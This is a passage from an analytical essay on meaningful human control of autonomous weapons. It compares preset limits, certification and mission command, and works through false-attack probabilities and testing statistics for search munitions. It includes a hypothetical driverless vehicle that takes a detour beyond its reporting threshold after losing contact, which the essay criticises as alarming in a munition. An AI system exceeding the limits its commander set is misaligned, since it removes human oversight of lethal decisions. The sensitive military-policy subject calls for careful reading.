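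States would find it hard to agree on the exceptions. In November 2026 they could not even agree to negotiate a treaty. If they adopted the strict default and then argued for years about exceptions, it would apply to nearly everything, and countries that rely on search munitions would have good reason not to join.

### Limits set before launch

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a person can control an unsupervised weapon by restricting in advance what it can do. For example, a munition with a range of five miles cannot attack a city 50 miles away. The user can also restrict where and when the munition searches, and specify what its sensors must detect before it attacks.

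Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects shape, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. The user could keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user could also require every sensor to agree before an attack, although a tank on soft ground may cause so little vibration that the weapon would not attack it.

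Such limits can greatly reduce the risk of a false attack. If only a tenth as many look-alikes are out at night in the earlier 50-square-kilometre example, the expected number of false declarations drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and the chance of a false attack drops from 39 percent to about 5 percent. This is the same result as searching ten square kilometres with a person stopping half of the mistakes.

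However, the limits depend on a prediction, and farmers sometimes harvest through the night when rain is on the way. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) compares the problem to archery. An expert archer allows for the wind and shoots during a lull, but a gust can still move the arrow. Control over a projectile therefore depends partly on how long it takes to arrive and what might change before it does.

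Wood also objects to control over "individual attacks". He thinks it amounts to a disguised ban, because it would rule out anti-missile systems and could treat each warhead of a multiple-warhead weapon as a separate attack. This complaint is fair against the strictest proposals but less fair against Roff and Moyes, whom he cites, because they accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects.

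Wood's own standard has the opposite problem, since very little fails it. He writes that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun, but is using it with gross negligence. By the same reasoning, a commander who knowingly accepts a 39 percent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle controls the munition, and any ban on the attack would have to come from other rules. Wood does require users to understand a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Even so, his standard excludes little more than "human control" alone, and Article 36 added the word "meaningful" because that phrase excluded too little.

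He is more demanding about software that advises people. A weapon extends the user's will if the user decides what to attack and the weapon carries out that decision. Software that recommends targets can do the reverse, because people start deferring to it instead of deciding for themselves. A planner who approves a Tomahawk target from a computer's list without much thought might therefore have less control than a commander who carefully restricts a search munition. Directive 3000.09 would still class the Tomahawk as semi-autonomous and the search munition as autonomous.

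### The Black Hawk shootdown and the case for certification

Cummings doubts that live control is worth much. In Technology and Society she gives an example from 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

A controller on an American radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone. Another controller on the same aircraft was talking to the F-15s but did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

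Cummings argues that time pressure, stress and incomplete information make mistakes likely when people have to identify a moving target that might be a threat. She would rather focus on "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. In the first, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions under which forces may attack it. In the second, engineers and the military must prove that the weapon identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and respects the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances.

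She would place the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed forces, under international standards that do not yet exist. She would also end the American policy of protecting weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents. If a weapon did prove better than people, she thinks commanders would be obliged to use it.

The shootdown supports only part of this argument. It shows that a person watching a target can still misidentify it. But the crew of the radar aircraft already had the most useful information, that friendly helicopters had permission to be there. Passing it on would probably have prevented the attack, even if the pilots had no more time to decide. Without it, a machine would have had to rely on telling the two types of helicopter apart, as the pilots had to.

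In Cummings's view, the Tomahawk already meets her standard if its target is fixed and well mapped. The search munition does not, because it would have to be shown to outperform people at finding moving targets. She opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, but her standard would in effect ban most search munitions until someone proves they can do this.

### Replies to certification

Certification of the target fails if the target file is wrong, as it was in Belgrade. Cummings sees clear accountability in such cases, but it comes only after people have been killed.

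Conditions can also change between approval and impact. Cummings suggests that a future weapon might detect a child in the last few seconds and divert itself to a less harmful spot. Devitt describes a similar case in which a child walks into the targeted building. Software that can only call off an attack should be much easier to accept than software that chooses what to attack, because its mistakes mostly waste missiles. An enemy could exploit it by painting children on a roof, but a navy might accept that risk.

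Testing is the most difficult part. Suppose that trained people attack the wrong object once in 100 attacks. Testers who want to be 95 percent confident that a weapon does better need n independent tests without a single mistake, where:

0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 298

If people make one mistake in 1,000, a weapon would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake to show that it does at least as well. LOCAAS had five successful flights. Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the tests, so snow, a crowded town or a new type of decoy would each require more tests. Bode and Watts write that complex weapons interact with their surroundings in too many ways to test them all. Simulation could provide enough tests at low cost, but Cummings warns against relying on it alone. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, she calls for physical test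 ranges and shared methods of evaluation.

Whether a weapon meets this standard also depends on which people it must outperform. A munition might choose targets better than a tired pilot with five seconds to decide, but worse than an analyst with drone video and an hour. The commander can sometimes wait for the analyst. Commanders may also use a better weapon more often. If it makes half as many mistakes per attack but they launch four times as many attacks, it will hit twice as many wrong targets.

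### Machine vision since 2019

Much of Cummings's case against search munitions rested on the limits of machine vision. She wrote that systems based on machine learning were "deeply flawed" at identifying objects, in driverless cars as well as weapons, and gave the example of software that misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions. Overturned vehicles are much more common on battlefields than in traffic. She expected no such system to outperform people in the near future, and said that nobody was using autonomous offensive weapons on real, changing battlefields.

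That last statement is out of date if the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right. Her view of driverless cars also looks too sweeping now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities.

Her conclusion about search munitions has held up better than her reasons for it. A driverless taxi follows mapped streets, can slow down when its software is uncertain, and rarely encounters deliberate disguise. A search munition has to cope with camouflage and decoys, and has little time for a second look. No army appears to have published a trial in which such a weapon beat trained people at choosing lawful targets in combat. The reported attacks in Ukraine show that armies are willing to use the technology, but provide little evidence of how often it is wrong.

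Cummings has become stricter about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a moratorium on using it to control or guide any weapon until researchers can predict when it will generate false information. The moratorium would not affect a munition that compares shapes with stored templates, as LOCAAS apparently did.

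### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to drop the word "control", which they take to mean direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Such oversight requires a communications link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They prefer "mission command", the principle by which many Western armies say they lead people. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of a mission and sets limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

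Their example is an imaginary driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to stay hidden, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after learning of it.

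This freedom is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in a search munition. If the munition lost contact while following a launcher, it might leave its permitted area and attack beside a village, because the commander's purpose was to destroy launchers. Wood's limits are safer here because the munition has no authority to relax them. Hepworth and colleagues insist on limits and careful testing, and they do not propose this freedom for search munitions. But if the limits were absolute, their idea would differ from Wood's mainly in name. Their idea would change almost nothing for a Tomahawk flying to a building, because the missile does not choose its target.

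Comparing the weapon with a human subordinate is also problematic because an officer who exceeds orders, unlike a weapon, can explain why and be punished. Hepworth and colleagues recognise that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and rely on the accountability of the whole military unit. But shared responsibility can leave nobody checking, as it did in Belgrade.

Their definition of control is also narrower than most. Horowitz and Scharre accept fire-and-forget weapons, and Wood's argument concerns only weapons that nobody can override. The complaint that control requires constant intervention therefore applies mostly to the stricter standards.

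### Which standards need one person to judge many weapons

The experiments on supervision matter a great deal for standards that require a person to make a separate judgment about each weapon while it is in the air, and hardly at all for the others.

| Standard | Tomahawk sent to a building | Search munition with no operator | Separate judgments in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judgment about each attack | Passes if the target information is accurate | Passes only if the search is small enough to count as one attack | Usually not |
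| Full awareness and the power to abort | Fails without a live view of the target | Fails | Yes, for every weapon |
| Informed use, as with existing weapons | Passes | Can pass if the commander knows the area and the error rate | No |
| Ability to question the machine's choice | Passes at target approval, weak in flight | Fails | Yes, if software chooses the targets |
| Control that varies with weapon and setting | Passes | Usually fails | Yes for most search munitions, no for Tomahawks |
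| Limits set before launch | Passes, unless planners merely defer to software | Passes with suitable limits | No |
| Certification | Passes | Fails until it outperforms people | No |
| Command | Passes | Could pass within the commander's limits | No |

For Tomahawks, standards that put the judgment before launch let the same staff check targets much more carefully. In the earlier example, 12 people had an hour to check 100 targets and could give each only five minutes. Before launch, they could spend an hour on each target and finish in about 12 hours, although the results would be older when the missiles arrived.

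Search munitions choose their targets in flight, so a force that wants to use hundreds of them under the stricter standards needs many more operators or must launch fewer at a time. *GURU* recounts a different arrangement, tried in DARPA's CODE programme, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications cut off. Such a commander can set the mission and its limits but cannot approve individual targets.

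Preset limits avoid the staffing problem, since one person can assess a valley once and then launch any number of munitions into it. But the risk of a false attack grows with each launch. If every munition has a 5 percent chance of a false attack and their errors are independent, 40 of them will make two false attacks on average, with an 87 percent chance of at least one. A commander who found 5 percent acceptable for one munition might not accept the risk from 40, so limits on area, time and target type also need a limit on the number of weapons.
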